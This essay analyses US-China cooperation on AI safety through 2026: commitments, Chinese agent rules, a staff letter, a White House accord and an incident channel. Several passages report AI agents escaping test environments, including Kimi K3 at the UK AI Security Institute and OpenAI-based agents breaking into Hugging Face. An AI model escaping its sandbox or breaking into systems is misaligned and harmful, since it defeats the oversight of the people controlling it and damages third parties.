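Chinese and American companies have mostly made their safety promises separately. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies signed a different set of voluntary commitments published by a Chinese government think tank.

China relies more on rules than on promises. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a policy issued in May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

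These rules make it harder to interpret Anthropic's finding that few leading Chinese developers publish safety test results, because a company might test its models for a regulator and publish nothing. But unpublished results don't reassure a rival government, and foreign researchers can't learn from them.

Outsiders can fill some of the gap because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight. Researchers said that Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in August. Chinese researchers can't study the best American models as easily. Anthropic bars users in China and OpenAI doesn't offer its services there, so a Chinese institute that wanted to test Claude would have to break Anthropic's rules or ask for an exception. These restrictions protect American companies against distillation, but they mean Chinese officials must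 rely on what those companies choose to publish.

This imbalance could shrink if Chinese companies kept their most advanced models private, because foreign researchers would lose the chance to test them. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the Chinese government has sent officials to AI companies to discuss limiting the release of these models.

The most useful exchange so far may have been unplanned. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to investigate the attack because more tightly restricted American models had been less helpful.

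### The staff letter and the White House accord

Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to prepare for a joint slowdown by supporting an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By August, more than 1,300 people had signed.

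Employees at the world's biggest AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow down AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, although Gold (2026) described the letter that way in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating research, and that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone. IFP points out that the letter doesn't justify its claims in any detail.

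The letter is good evidence that many people inside American companies want a way to cooperate. It is much weaker evidence about China, because Metz and Ghaffary name only American employers in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt to*, and the letter appeals only to the US government.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has only American signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Each developer is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses it, and a committee of the company's board makes sure any problems get fixed.

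Trump called the accord "morally binding". But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors. It also doesn't require companies to tell the government about accidents, according to Delo, and neither does any federal law. That is a problem for the two governments' main joint project, a channel for warning each other about such accidents.

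### What governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese state radio, relayed by 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, described the exchange as thorough and constructive but said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The talks produced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

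Xi and Trump then met three times in 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date. The United States had not issued a similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

The September summit in Washington produced the firmest result. Before the summit, on September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Bessent wanted shared procedures for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. On September 26, both governments announced in writing that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue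 in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for*, he adds that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. China's government has more power over companies than the US government does, but it divides oversight of AI among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff, according to Delo.

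Trump showed little enthusiasm for going further. When asked about working with China on AI, he said a country in the lead doesn't want to share, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. He also said he and Xi had spent little time on AI and mostly discussed his decision to rename it.

In November, American officials' spoken claims went well beyond the written record. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bucknall and colleagues would probably count general testing practices among the safer things to share, as long as neither country revealed how it tests for weapons knowledge.

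Trump and Xi met on November 19. In its written account, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent told a television interviewer that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) gives no details.

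Bessent's claim is the most important of these, but VOA later reported that no written statement from the meeting included the military agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese version, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent may have described a real understanding, but the two governments could easily remember it differently.

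| Meeting | In writing | Only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | China's account of an exchange of views | No agreement announced |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No further AI agreement announced |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China announces an AI dialogue | Trump says he raised cyberattacks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both announce an incident channel and a November dialogue | Trump says a leader doesn't want to share |
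| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China promises more AI cooperation | American officials describe guardrails and human control of military AI |

Chinese AI experts have rejected calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier development, and argue that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

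### Whether cooperation followed the gap

The American and Chinese governments agreed on more in 2026 than in 2024, as Chinese developers' lag behind American ones shrank. This is consistent with the idea that near-equal rivals cooperate better, but fear of accidents and better relations could also explain the increase.

| Step | Chinese lag at the time | Recent cause for alarm | Diplomatic occasion |
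|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | 14 months | No comparable AI accident | Biden and Xi had discussed AI in 2023 |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Between 4 and 14 months | No comparable AI accident | Biden and Xi's last meeting as presidents |
| China announces a dialogue, May 2026 | 5 to 8 months | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in April | Beijing summit |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | About 4 months | OpenAI agents' break-in, in July | Washington summit |
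| Promise of more cooperation, November 2026 | Under 3 months | Further escapes by AI agents | Shenzhen summit |

The lags come from different measures, and the September figure is for open-weight models, so the column shows only a rough trend.

The size of the capability gap is a poor explanation for when the two countries have cooperated. They held their first official talks on AI in the same month that China's lag, as measured by Epoch AI, was longest. The lag was much shorter in 2025, but the two countries spent much of that year in a trade war and announced no comparable AI agreement.

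Beliefs about the gap may matter more than measurements of it. In July 2026, Chow said the American lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks, while scaling01 put Kimi K3 more than four months behind. Trump kept insisting that the United States was far ahead. If he believed that, he didn't agree to the channel because he feared a near-equal, so the argument that parity encourages cooperation can't explain his decision. Such a belief may also explain why he refused to share more.

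Chris McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst who compared the two countries' chip production, told a panel that talks on cooperation are harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He also suspected that the September results were near the most that present relations would allow.

The record doesn't support Anthropic's view much better. The United States had its largest measured lead when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, and they reached no agreement. But neither government had yet seen AI agents break into companies by themselves, so both had less reason to make concessions than they do now.

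The September agreement fits a fear of accidents. An incident channel would be an obvious response to the break-in at Hugging Face, and Bessent's list of threats included uncontrollable agents. Chinese officials had similar worries. On September 14, a Chinese standards body warned of AI's tendency toward "recursive self-improvement", the danger that Amodei had stressed two days earlier. That same day, the state-owned *China Daily* attacked the American calls for a slowdown as self-serving but wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). So Beijing could reject a slowdown and accept a warning system without contradicting itself.

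However, fear explains the timing less well. China announced the dialogue two months before the break-in. The White House had already announced after the May summit, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that Xi would visit Washington in the fall, so the September meeting would have taken place even without an accident.

Diplomacy probably determined when the two countries acted, since most of the steps came at a summit. But governments save many kinds of announcements for summits, so the timing doesn't explain why they chose these steps. Fear of accidents probably shaped that choice. The capability gap seems to have mattered less than either.

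Five steps under two American presidents are too few to establish whether the size of the gap affects cooperation. In 2026 the gap narrowed, AI agents caused more serious incidents, and the leaders met three times, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes on cooperation. None of the five steps limited how fast either country develops AI, so they can't show whether a large or a small lead would make a joint slowdown easier. They resemble the 1963 nuclear test ban, which addressed a shared danger, more than the 1972 freeze on missile launchers.

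The trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10, 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and Washington tightened its chip controls only days before the Shenzhen summit. If the truce collapses, that could provide a clearer test of whether shared fear can sustain some cooperation without good relations. It can if officials still use the channel to report an accident. If they stop answering each other, the agreement depended on the summits.
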